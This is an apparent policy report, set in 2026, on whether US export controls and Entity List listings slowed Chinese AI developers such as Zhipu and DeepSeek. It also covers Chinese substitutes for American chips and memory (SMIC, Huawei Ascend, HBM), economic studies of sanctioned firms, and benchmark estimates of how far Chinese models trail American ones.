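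Training GLM-5 would have taken about 4.8 million chip-hours on H100 chips running at 40 percent of their peak speed, or 20 days on 10,000 chips. A company that can rent or buy that many chips, or a larger number of weaker ones, does not have to delay a model of this size. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. GLM-5, a far better model released three years later, used about a third as much compute in its initial training. Zhipu may have avoided delays partly by keeping its training runs small.

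### The same count for unlisted rivals

Many developers sped up their releases in 2025, so Zhipu's faster pace is hard to interpret without a comparison. The next table counts the main numbered models of four Chinese developers before and after January 16, 2025. It ends in February 2026, when Zhipu released GLM-5 and Alibaba released Qwen3.5. The averages exclude intervals that span the January date.

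| Developer | Models from January 2024 to mid-January 2025 | Average interval | Models from mid-January 2025 to February 2026 | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu (listed) | GLM-4, GLM-4-Plus | 225 days | GLM-4.5, GLM-4.6, GLM-4.7, GLM-5 | 66 days |
| DeepSeek | V2, V2.5, V3 | 117 days | R1, V3.1, V3.2 | 158 days |
| Alibaba | Qwen1.5, Qwen2, Qwen2.5 | 114 days | Qwen3, Qwen3.5 | 293 days |
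| Moonshot | None with a number | – | Kimi K1.5, K2, K2.5 | 186 days |

Zhipu's average interval shrank by 159 days, while DeepSeek's grew by 41 and Alibaba's by 179. These changes probably reflect how each company names its models more than the effect of the listing, since there is no obvious reason why losing access to suppliers would speed up Zhipu's releases. Alibaba released dozens of models during these years, many of them under the same version number. Adding two of them, Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, to the second period cuts its average from 293 days to 128. Adding Kimi K2 Thinking cuts Moonshot's from 186 to 124.

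The averages also leave out the long gap around Zhipu's listing, which a count of releases after the listing avoids. In the following 13 and a half months, Zhipu released four main models, DeepSeek and Moonshot three each, and Alibaba two, or four with the Max versions. By that measure, Zhipu was about as fast as its rivals or slightly faster. A large and lasting delay caused by the listing should have shown up in this count, but a delay of a few weeks per model would not.

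Zhipu kept up its pace while releasing models that people wanted. Shen (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model*, reports that GLM-5.2, which came out 17 months after the listing and while Anthropic's best models were suspended, was the first Chinese model in the global top three on a major benchmark.

### Zhipu's account of its chips

Zhipu said on the day of the announcement that the listing would not materially affect its business, because it had all the core technology for large models itself. The company had an incentive to reassure its customers, and in the statement, which Geopolitechs reproduces, it did not say where it got its chips.

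Zhipu's statements to investors before it sold shares in Hong Kong are better evidence, since a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors. Zhipu said that its entity listing had done no material harm because it had not relied on any item covered by American export rules between 2022 and mid-2025. Its directors expected no material harm in the near future, provided the United States did not expand the restrictions. Zhipu also warned that it relied on other companies for computing resources and that a disruption or price change could hurt it.

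The claim that Zhipu used nothing covered by the rules is surprising. In January 2025, TechCentral carried a Bloomberg report that existing bans on advanced chips were already limiting Zhipu's access to the best hardware, which suggests that the company wanted American chips. Zhipu may have rented them. BIS did not regulate rented compute until November 2026, so Zhipu could have trained on American chips without legally relying on anything covered by the rules. It could also have used Chinese chips. Z.ai says it trained one model, the image generator GLM-Image, entirely on Chinese chips, but it doesn't say this about GLM-5 in that model's release notes.

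Zhipu's accounts show no sign that it lost access to compute after the listing. In the first half of 2025, its research spending rose 86 percent from a year earlier, to 1.59 billion yuan. Zhipu attributed the increase partly to buying much more computing from other companies. Its computing bill for serving customers more than quadrupled, to 36 million yuan. Higher prices could explain part of these increases, but Zhipu clearly still had suppliers.

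Investors didn't abandon the company either. By late 2025 it had raised more than 8.3 billion yuan over eight funding rounds, and it went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. The start-up loses so much money that losing investors could have delayed its next model sooner than losing access to chips.

A shortage of chips became a problem when demand grew. In January 2026 Zhipu cut daily sales of its coding subscription to a fifth of their previous level because it lacked the compute to serve everyone. In September a Zhipu executive said the computing bottleneck had eased, and the company raised its forecast of annual recurring revenue to $3 billion, according to a headline in *AI进化速递丨智谱推出GLM-5.3-FlashX* (漆, 2026).

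The shortage therefore affected access to Zhipu's models more visibly than their release dates. Zhipu released GLM-5 only three weeks after it began limiting subscriptions. Usage limits are a weak sign of sanctions, though, because developers without export restrictions impose them too. Anthropic, for example, introduced weekly limits for heavy users of its coding tool in 2025. Blaming the listing for Zhipu's shortage would require evidence that an otherwise similar unlisted company could have met the demand that Zhipu couldn't.

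Zhipu's directors had assumed that the restrictions would not expand, but the November 2026 rule on rented compute expanded them. That rule also applies to Chinese companies that are not on the Entity List, and it is too recent to explain a delay in releasing GLM-5.5, which Zhipu had started training well before the rule.

### DeepSeek's late models

The best-documented delay concerns DeepSeek, which is not on the Entity List. Reuters reported in February 2025 that the company planned to release R2, the successor to R1, by early May and wanted to release it sooner. DeepSeek had not released it by the end of May. In August the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips after R1's success, and that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on them, even with help from a team of Huawei engineers. It went back to Nvidia chips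 for training and kept Huawei's for running the model. Slow labeling of the training data also contributed to the delay, according to the report.

Instead of releasing R2, DeepSeek built a reasoning mode into V3.1, which it released on August 21. The delay was about three and a half months if V3.1 counts as R2's replacement, or nearly a year if V4 does. Outsiders cannot tell which figure is right without knowing what DeepSeek intended R2 to be.

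V4 also came out later than expected. In January 2026, journalists expected it in mid-February, around the Lunar New Year, but DeepSeek released it in April. Some reports linked the delay to adapting the model to Huawei's chips. DeepSeek had announced neither expected date, so both delays are measured against what unnamed sources had told reporters. Developers often miss such dates for reasons unrelated to export controls.

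Still, the account of the failed training runs is specific, and it fits what engineers would expect from a change of hardware. Responsibility for the delay is less clear. US export rules had made Nvidia's best chips unavailable, but DeepSeek had trained V3 and R1 on the weaker ones it could get. It switched to Huawei because the Chinese government wanted it to. The government might have cared less about Huawei's chips if the US had not restricted Nvidia's, so the American rules probably contributed to the delay. But DeepSeek could have avoided at least this part of it if it had been free to choose its own hardware.

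DeepSeek also continued to release smaller models. According to 快科技, it released a new version of V4.1 Flash in October 2026, before China's larger flagship models had come out. A count of all DeepSeek's releases could therefore miss a delay to its large models.

### Other explanations for the dates

The country-wide chip rules apply to all four companies, so comparing Zhipu with its rivals measures only the added effect of an Entity List entry. If the rules delayed every Chinese developer by six months and the listing delayed Zhipu by another week, Zhipu would still look about as fast as DeepSeek. The similar release counts therefore provide little evidence about whether the chip rules work. They do suggest that blacklisting a developer whose chip supply is already restricted has little further effect.

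A listing also covers ordinary equipment and software, but Zhipu could get much of this through the companies that rented it computing power.

The rivals have faced restrictions too. The Pentagon listed Alibaba in June 2026, and BIS listed its Apex unit in November. Both listings came after the period in the second table, but they make Alibaba less useful for any later comparison. The Inspur entries may have affected all four developers from March 2025, and suppliers may have become wary of DeepSeek once they expected BIS to list it. If restrictions also slow the unlisted companies, a comparison understates the effect on the listed one.

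BIS also chose its targets for traits that may themselves affect release pace. It listed Zhipu partly because of the quality of its AI research, and in January 2025 Zhipu was one of a handful of start-ups that had raised money at high valuations. Such a company would probably have sped up its releases even without the listing, which could hide a delay the listing caused. BIS also accuses its targets of working for the military, and a company with many government customers may put less effort into publishing new models, which could make a listing appear to cause a delay when it didn't.

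The companies whose listings were held back could provide a better test. DeepSeek and the others stayed off the list because of trade talks, not because of anything they did, so they should resemble the companies that BIS listed more closely than an ordinary rival does. A researcher could compare the two groups, but only a few of the held-back names are public, and most of the companies make chips or chipmaking equipment, not AI models.

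Zhipu is so far the only listed developer with a long series of large language models from both before and after its listing, but its GLM-4 series has only one full interval between releases before the listing. The later intervals range from 52 to 97 days, with a standard deviation of about 16 days. If the listing added ten days to each release, nobody could distinguish that delay from ordinary variation.

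Release dates also don't show whether a developer dropped a planned model or trained one with a third of the compute it wanted. The public knows about R2 only because people talked to reporters. A developer that expects a shortage can cut its plans before anyone outside hears of them and release the smaller model on schedule. Such losses would have to show up as lower model quality compared with developers who can buy all the chips they can pay for.

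## How soon sanctioned firms found substitutes

A Chinese developer that can't buy American chips can train smaller models or rent chips abroad, but it still depends on American rules until someone in China makes a good replacement. Chinese supercomputing centers and Huawei lost American supplies years before the AI chip rules appeared. Their experience gives some idea of how long a replacement takes and how good it is.

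### Supercomputers after 2015

In 2014 the fastest supercomputer in the world was Tianhe-2, in the Chinese city of Guangzhou. According to TOP500's *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel With a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China* (2015), it was the largest collection anywhere of Intel's Xeon processors and Xeon Phi accelerators, which Intel had sold at a discount of nearly 70 percent. Silicon UK's *US Bans Intel From Chinese Supercomputer Upgrades* gives Tianhe-2's speed as more than 33 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). Its theoretical peak was about 57 petaflops, and its operators planned to raise that to 110 petaflops in 2015 with newer Intel chips, according to *US government blocks Intel, Chinese collaboration over nuclear fears, national security* (2015).

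In August 2014 the Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a license to ship chips to Inspur for certain supercomputer projects, and it then refused the license, as Intel confirmed to The Register (2015). In February 2015 the department put the supercomputing center in Guangzhou and three other institutions on the Entity List. eWeek's *U.S. Blocks Intel From Supplying Chips for Chinese Supercomputers* attributes the decision to fears that Tianhe-2 and an older machine were helping China with nuclear tests.

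The upgraded Tianhe-2 entered the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers in June 2018, about three years after the planned date. China's National University of Defense Technology had replaced the Intel accelerators with its own chip, the Matrix-2000, but kept the old Intel Xeon processors. The upgraded machine's peak performance was about 101 petaflops, a little below the original target.

Another Chinese machine had overtaken Tianhe-2 by then. Sunway TaihuLight, in Wuxi, took first place in June 2016, 16 months after the listing, with a measured speed of 93 petaflops and processors designed in China. Developing this substitute took longer than those 16 months. Chinese engineers had built a smaller supercomputer from an earlier Sunway chip in 2011, and they must have been well into the design of TaihuLight when BIS acted, though the listing may have made their work more urgent.

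TaihuLight was also worse than its ranking suggests. The ranking uses a test that mainly measures arithmetic speed, on which TaihuLight was nearly three times as fast as Tianhe-2. On another standard test, which moves much more data in and out of memory, TaihuLight reached only 0.37 petaflops, compared with 0.58 for Tianhe-2. Many scientific programs resemble the second test more than the first. Slow memory is a serious weakness in Chinese AI chips too.

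BIS later restricted the makers of the substitutes too. In June 2019 it listed the supercomputer company Sugon, the institute behind the Sunway machines, and affiliates of Hygon, which based its processors on a design licensed from the American company AMD. Hygon did not get AMD's later designs and had to develop further versions itself. In April 2021 BIS added seven more organizations, including the chip designers Phytium and Sunway Microelectronics and four national supercomputing centers (US Department of Commerce, *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List*, 2021). It allowed them no license exceptions and reviewed license applications under a presumption of denial (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2021). Phytium designed its processors in China, but TSMC made them in Taiwan and reportedly stopped taking Phytium's orders.

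China kept building faster machines despite these listings. In 2021 a Chinese team won a leading supercomputing prize for a calculation that ran at more than 1,000 petaflops on a new Sunway system. By then, Chinese centers had stopped submitting their fastest machines to the TOP500, so outsiders could no longer compare them properly.

The supercomputer case shows that a government can replace foreign chips in a few showpiece machines within about three years, and sooner if its engineers have already started. China's AI developers have a harder problem because they need hundreds of thousands of chips a year at prices their customers will ultimately cover, whereas TaihuLight needed about 41,000 processors and the state could pay whatever they cost.

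### Huawei's lost phone business

Huawei needed a substitute in large numbers. BIS listed the company in May 2019 for violating American sanctions on Iran, according to *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024). Huawei was then the world's largest maker of telecommunications equipment and a close rival of Samsung and Apple in phones. Google had to stop supplying its apps and services for new Huawei phones, and Huawei developed its own operating system.

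The listing alone had little effect on Huawei's total sales. Revenue rose 19 percent in 2019, to 859 billion yuan, and another 4 percent in 2020. Huawei had stockpiled parts, and some American chipmakers resumed sales within weeks because their foreign-made chips contained too little American content for the rules to apply. TSMC continued to make the processors Huawei designed.

In May 2020 BIS closed that route by extending the foreign direct product rule to Huawei's chips, and TSMC's deliveries ended in mid-September. Huawei's revenue fell 29 percent in 2021, to 637 billion yuan. Its phone shipments fell from 240 million in 2019 to about 35 million in 2021. Its share of the world phone market dropped from about a fifth in the spring of 2020, when it was briefly the largest seller, to under 3 percent. Part of the drop came from the sale of its cheaper Honor brand in November 2020, though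 Huawei sold Honor because it could not get enough parts for it.

Huawei then had to use inferior parts. The American chip designer Qualcomm obtained licenses to sell it processors, but only versions without 5G. As a result, although Huawei was a leading supplier of 5G networks, its new flagship phones lacked 5G for about two years.

Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro in August 2023, almost three years after its last delivery from TSMC. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest chip manufacturer, made the phone's processor on a 7-nanometer process. TSMC had made Huawei's 2020 flagship chip on a more advanced 5-nanometer process. (Process names are no longer exact measurements, but a smaller number means that more transistors fit in the same space.) Today in the Markets reports that testers found the new chip's performance comparable to that of Qualcomm chips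 that were one or two years old. Apple moved to 3-nanometer chips a few weeks after Huawei's release.

By the second quarter of 2025, Huawei was again the best-selling phone brand in China, with about 18 percent of the market. It has not regained its position abroad, where customers expect Google's apps. Huawei's total revenue reached 862 billion yuan in 2024, still slightly less than in 2020.

The foundry cutoff left Huawei without a competitive processor of its own for about three years, and its sales took at least four years to recover. Huawei could survive this because it had other large businesses, and it spent 143 billion yuan on research in the year its revenue collapsed. A start-up that loses money every year, as Zhipu does, could hardly wait three years to replace its main supplier. But a start-up can rent other companies' chips, which a phone maker cannot do because every phone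 it sells needs a processor inside.

### SMIC and its older machines

SMIC was itself on the Entity List when it made Huawei's chip. BIS had added it in December 2020, but Crosignani and colleagues note that the presumption of denial, the strictest part of the entry, covered only items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometers or below. Much of the equipment for such chips can also be used to make older ones, and suppliers could apply to sell it under a more lenient review.

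In 2022 the research firm TechInsights found a 7-nanometer SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine. The machine had apparently been on sale since July 2021, only seven months after SMIC was listed. TSMC had started mass-producing 7-nanometer chips in 2018.

SMIC achieved this without extreme ultraviolet machines, which the Dutch government had not let ASML sell to China. Older machines use light with a longer wavelength and cannot print such fine patterns in one pass, so SMIC prints a dense layer in several passes, each slightly offset from the last. Each extra pass takes time and can misalign the pattern, so the factory produces fewer wafers and a larger share of the chips is faulty. Chinese companies bought the older machines from ASML for years before the Netherlands restricted those too.

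SMIC has made less progress since. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, half as many as the TSMC process Nvidia uses for its newest chips. SMIC's next process will be only about 20 percent denser. Epoch AI doesn't expect SMIC to get beyond the equivalent of 5 nanometers, which TSMC reached in 2020, before the end of the decade.

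SMIC doesn't publish its yield, the share of chips that work. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, SMIC gets substantially fewer good chips from each wafer than TSMC does with similar processes. The same article cites a JP Morgan estimate that turning a wafer into finished Ascend processors, Huawei's line of AI chips, takes about eight months, compared with about three months for similar work at TSMC. A Chinese developer that suddenly needs more chips therefore has to wait much longer for them.

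SMIC can probably make enough processors for Huawei. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. In its baseline forecast, Ascend production needs at most 20,000. The main shortage is now in memory.

### Ascend output and the memory shortage

South Korean and American companies make nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Before the United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks, enough for one to two million Ascend chips by Epoch AI's estimate. Huawei also had a stock of processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. It had obtained more than 2.9 million of them from TSMC by getting around the controls, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly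 faces a critical shortage*.

Many of the "domestic" chips that Huawei sold in 2024 and 2025 contained foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, its best AI chip of 2025, found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Ascend sales in those years are therefore a flawed measure of the controls, because some of those chips used parts that Huawei had bought before the rules took effect or obtained despite them.

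Epoch AI expects the memory stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips this year, up from 800,000 in 2025, and breaks the total down by memory source. The last column below is calculated from Epoch AI's figures, counting each Ascend 950 as half an Nvidia H100.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | Approximate share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
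| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 43% |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 39% |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 14% |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 5% |

More than two-fifths of the computing power in this year's Ascend chips thus depends on foreign memory. Chinese HBM accounts for about a seventh, though that estimate may be too high. Downing (2026) reported in late November, in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named the source of the memory it ships as its own.

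China's largest memory maker, CXMT, plans to begin limited production of an advanced type of memory called HBM3E by the end of the year. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) relays a Reuters report that only 20 to 30 percent of its chips are usable, compared with around 70 percent at SK Hynix. In tests, they performed more like the previous generation of SK Hynix's memory. CXMT is going ahead because Chinese AI chipmakers can't get enough memory any other way. Huawei and three Chinese competitors raised their prices by 20 to 50 percent in September as memory became more expensive, so Chinese developers are paying more for a still inferior substitute.

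The shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has also affected the design of Huawei's chips. The 950PR uses slower memory, which suits the first stage of answering a user, when the model processes the whole request at once. The 950DT has faster memory for the next stage, when the model generates its answer piece by piece and must fetch its weights from memory for each piece. Splitting the work this way lets Huawei keep its scarce HBM for the chips that need it most.

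### How Ascend compares with Nvidia

The Ascend 950 performs 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 8,000. That is about half the TPP of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, and less than a sixth of that of the B300, a more recent Nvidia chip. Its rated performance is also lower than that of Huawei's older 910C, which has about 80 percent of the H100's performance, judging by Epoch AI's totals. When Huawei moved from TSMC's dies to SMIC's, it gave the 950 much smaller ones, which reduced the chip's computing power. It probably did so because large dies have more defects when SMIC makes them.

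The gap narrows when price and memory are taken into account. If an Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000 and an Nvidia B300 about $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar but no more memory bandwidth per dollar. Ascend is therefore a much better substitute for running models, where bandwidth often matters most, than for training them. In a Bloomberg report carried by Gulf News, *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a person with direct knowledge described a possible later Ascend chip as strong enough to train models for major clients, not just run them.

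Huawei also makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's racks, and a system due this quarter links 8,192. At that size the chips can't all exchange data at full speed at once, so a program runs well only if most of the traffic stays between neighboring chips. Huawei hasn't published measurements showing how often this happens.

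Huawei is furthest behind in total output. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 production equals 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's equals 23 million, so Huawei makes less than 4 percent as much computing power, which is close to the figure Anthropic cites. Tom's Hardware puts Huawei's expected AI chip revenue for the year at $12 billion, which Nvidia's data-center business earns in about ten days.

Huawei's output is more usefully compared with what Chinese developers would have bought without any restrictions. Before the 2023 rules, China and the other affected countries accounted for 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's data-center sales. The same share in 2026 would equal 4.6 to 5.8 million H100s, of which Huawei replaces roughly 15 to 19 percent. Other Chinese chipmakers, such as Cambricon, raise that figure somewhat, but they compete with Huawei for the same memory. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong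 Kong in November equal about two-thirds of Huawei's production for the whole year. Beijing would have let them in if it were considering only its developers' needs in 2026.

How many AI chips Huawei can make in the coming years depends mainly on its supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output would stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply in 2028, its output would reach only 11 percent of Nvidia's. Under optimistic assumptions about new memory factories, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That would be enough to train many large models, but it is less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

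*China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that Huawei has brought its Ascend 960DT forward by three quarters, to early 2027. But an earlier design doesn't provide more memory, and the Ascend chip that should roughly match Nvidia's B200 of 2024 is not due until late 2028. On this evidence, Chinese AI chips are about four years behind, and the gap is unlikely to close this decade.

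### Models trained on Ascend

Huawei has shown that its chips can train large models. In 2025 it reported training Pangu Ultra, with 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 Ascend chips. At six operations per parameter per token, this took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, more than Zhipu appears to have used for the initial training of GLM-5. Huawei also trained a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascend chips. Neither model became as widely used as DeepSeek's or Alibaba's.

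Other companies have had mixed results. iFlytek lost a few months moving its training to Ascend, whereas DeepSeek failed to complete a training run on it even with Huawei's engineers present. Much of the difficulty is in the software. Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, is nearly two decades old, and developers worldwide have found and reported its faults. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018. Huawei's own researchers can get a fault in CANN fixed, or design a model to avoid it, much more easily than a customer can.

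This disadvantage could shrink if the controls push more developers onto Huawei's chips and the software improves with use, as Jensen Huang warned. Epoch AI thinks this has barely begun, because Chinese developers still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them. The shift will also stay limited while there are too few Ascend chips to meet demand.

### Studies of many firms

A few famous companies may not be typical, so economists have compared hundreds of sanctioned firms with others. Their usual method is called difference-in-differences:

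effect = change in sanctioned firms − change in similar unsanctioned firms

If sanctioned firms' sales fall by 10 percent while similar firms' sales rise by 5 percent, the estimated effect of the sanctions is a drop of about 15 percentage points. This method works only if both groups' sales would have followed the same trend without the sanctions. Researchers can check whether the trends matched before the sanctions, but not whether they would have continued to match.

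#### Suppliers and customers

Crosignani and colleagues studied American firms whose Chinese customers BIS had put on the Entity List or one of two similar lists. They used a database of business relationships to match 92 Chinese targets to 358 suppliers, which they followed for three years before and after each listing. In the weeks after an announcement, the suppliers' share prices fell by an average of 2.5 percent, a loss in market value of $857 million per company and $130 billion in total. Their revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their employment by 6.6 percent. The suppliers didn't find enough new customers in the United States or allied countries to make up for the loss.

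This supports critics who say controls hurt American companies. It is weaker evidence that the companies lost their technological lead, because their investment in buildings and equipment didn't fall significantly. The share-price figure is a one-time fall in value, not an annual loss. The results describe ordinary suppliers, not a company like Nvidia in 2026, whose chips are in short supply.

The suppliers also pulled back from Chinese customers that BIS had not listed. They ended relationships with these customers 50 to 75 percent more often than comparable firms did, and formed 60 to 68 percent fewer new relationships with Chinese customers, perhaps because they feared that goods would be resold to a listed company. This suggests that a listing like Zhipu's may also make suppliers warier of its unlisted rivals.

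The sanctioned Chinese firms lost American suppliers and gained Chinese ones, and their total number of suppliers didn't change significantly. Revenue rose at foreign firms that already supplied them, particularly those in countries allied with the United States. This is the best statistical evidence that sanctioned firms find substitutes within about three years. But the supplier data cover only relationships, so a company that replaced TSMC with SMIC would be recorded as having the same number of suppliers, even if its chips were two generations older.

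#### Sales and jobs

*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) uses financial accounts from 2012 to 2024 to compare Chinese organizations on the Entity List with similar firms. It covers the 149 of 1,227 listed organizations that had enough data. Listing reduced revenue by 58 percent, employment by 33 percent and total assets by 36 percent. It had no significant effect on the solvency ratio, a sign of whether a company can pay its debts, so the typical listed firm survived, though much smaller.

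If these firms replaced their suppliers and still lost more than half their revenue, the replacements may have been worse or more expensive, or the listing may have scared away customers as well. The firms may also have moved business into new companies that BIS had not listed, in which case some of the lost 58 percent of revenue would appear in those companies' accounts. Albertson and colleagues couldn't observe this systematically, which is a serious gap because a separately incorporated subsidiary usually escapes its parent's listing.

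The study's average can be a poor guide to a particular AI developer, such as Zhipu. Zhipu's spending on research and on serving customers grew quickly after its entity listing, as demand for language models surged. The firms in the study come from 57 industries, and most probably had no similar boom to offset the loss of American parts.

Government support can also hide the harm from sanctions. Albertson and colleagues describe conflicting studies of Russian firms that Western governments sanctioned after 2014. One found substantial losses in revenue, assets and jobs, but another found that targeted firms increased their revenue and capital even though they imported less. Russian subsidies, contracts and loans to the targeted firms may explain the difference, along with the harm to other firms competing with them for credit. Chinese AI companies with state investors could also appear unharmed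 while the government covers part of their losses.

#### Patents and research

Studies disagree on whether sanctions reduce or increase firms' innovation. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), matched 182 sanctioned firms to others with similar patent histories. It found that sanctioned firms filed 9.9 percent fewer patents, or 14.0 percent fewer when the count was adjusted for how often later patents cited them. Zhang et al. (2025) studied companies with shares traded in mainland China from 2017 to 2022 and found that entity listing significantly increased both patent applications and research spending. Albertson and colleagues cite four other studies that also found more innovation.

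The World Bank paper offers a partial explanation. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Firms without such partners filed more patents than before, so a sample with few American partnerships could show an increase. Firms with the largest stock of earlier patents also suffered less. Patents may also rise because a firm has to reinvent something it used to buy. Han, Jiang and Mei (2024), in *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, found that Chinese firms in fields that were separating from American technology patented more but earned less. Sanctioned firms and their customers did worse, while their Chinese suppliers became more productive.

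That last result fits the Ascend case. The controls have made work harder for developers that use chips, while giving Chinese chip and memory makers more customers and a reason to improve. Whether that counts as a success depends on how long the developers' difficulties last, which the patent studies can't show because most track firms for only a few years.

Patents are also a poor measure of progress in language models. Developers gain more from training runs, published papers and experienced engineers, and a patent filed in China may have little to do with a model's quality. The finding about American partners is more relevant because it suggests that losing contact with foreign researchers can hurt a firm even if it finds substitute parts. For Chinese AI developers, that loss is limited as long as they can still read American papers and hire people who have worked in American laboratories.

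## Whether the gap with American developers has widened

If a shortage of chips makes Chinese models worse instead of later, tests against American models should reveal the loss. Testers usually express the difference as a lag:

lag = date of the comparison − date when a leading model first reached the same score

As of December 2026, the best Chinese model with published weights is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives its score as 337 on the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level around September 1, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, a lag of 64 days. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, because no newer open-weight model had done better. But Moonshot had been selling access to the model since October 23, according to *Introducing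 Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), and the lag to that date is only 52 days.

The same two models can be seven weeks or three months apart, depending on how the lag is counted. A lag counted up to the present grows every day until the next Chinese model comes out, so it is longest just before a release.

### Recent measurements

Most published figures compare open-weight models with closed ones. In 2026 this is nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

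Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). In October, Epoch AI therefore put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The lag was about four months when GLM-5.3 was released in August. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

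In the summer, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a similar lag. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks and let them attack simulated company networks on their own. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old American model, but on the networks it matched only one that was nearly seven months old.

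The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) covers more subjects. It treats models like students taking an exam, where each model has a capability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance of success depends on the difference between them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI fits capability scores to all the results, on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. In May 2026 it scored DeepSeek's V4 Pro at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before it.

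Other estimates are much lower. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb applies the same method to Artificial Analysis' main index and gets a gap of two to three and a half months for recent models. The gap is even smaller in the developers' own test results.

| Who tested, and on what | Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Lag of GLM-5.2 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, on benchmarks it chose | About 2 months | Up to 2 months (coding only) |
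| Artificial Analysis index, as calculated by yaroslavvb | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | More than 7 months | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | 8 months | 6 months |

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation in 2025 to declare that "American AI dominates". A reader might therefore suspect CAISI of exaggerating the lag, but it chose its benchmarks for V4 Pro before it saw the results and, like the British institute, it found GLM-5.2 about level with Claude Opus 4.6 on cybersecurity.

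### Public tests and private ones

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail by roughly four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance.

GLM-5.2 also came close to Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a public test but fell far behind it on a private one. It scored 91 percent against Mythos Preview's 93 on GPQA Diamond, the public set of graduate-level science questions, and 42 percent against 80 on PortBench, a CAISI test in which models rewrite software in another programming language.

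Public benchmarks make the lag look shorter than it is in unfamiliar work. Developers may train their models to do well on well-known benchmarks, which would raise public scores more than general ability. The comparison between GPQA and PortBench doesn't prove that Zhipu did this, because the two tests also differ in difficulty. Every good model scores above 90 percent on GPQA, so it can no longer separate them, whatever they were trained on, while PortBench is much harder.

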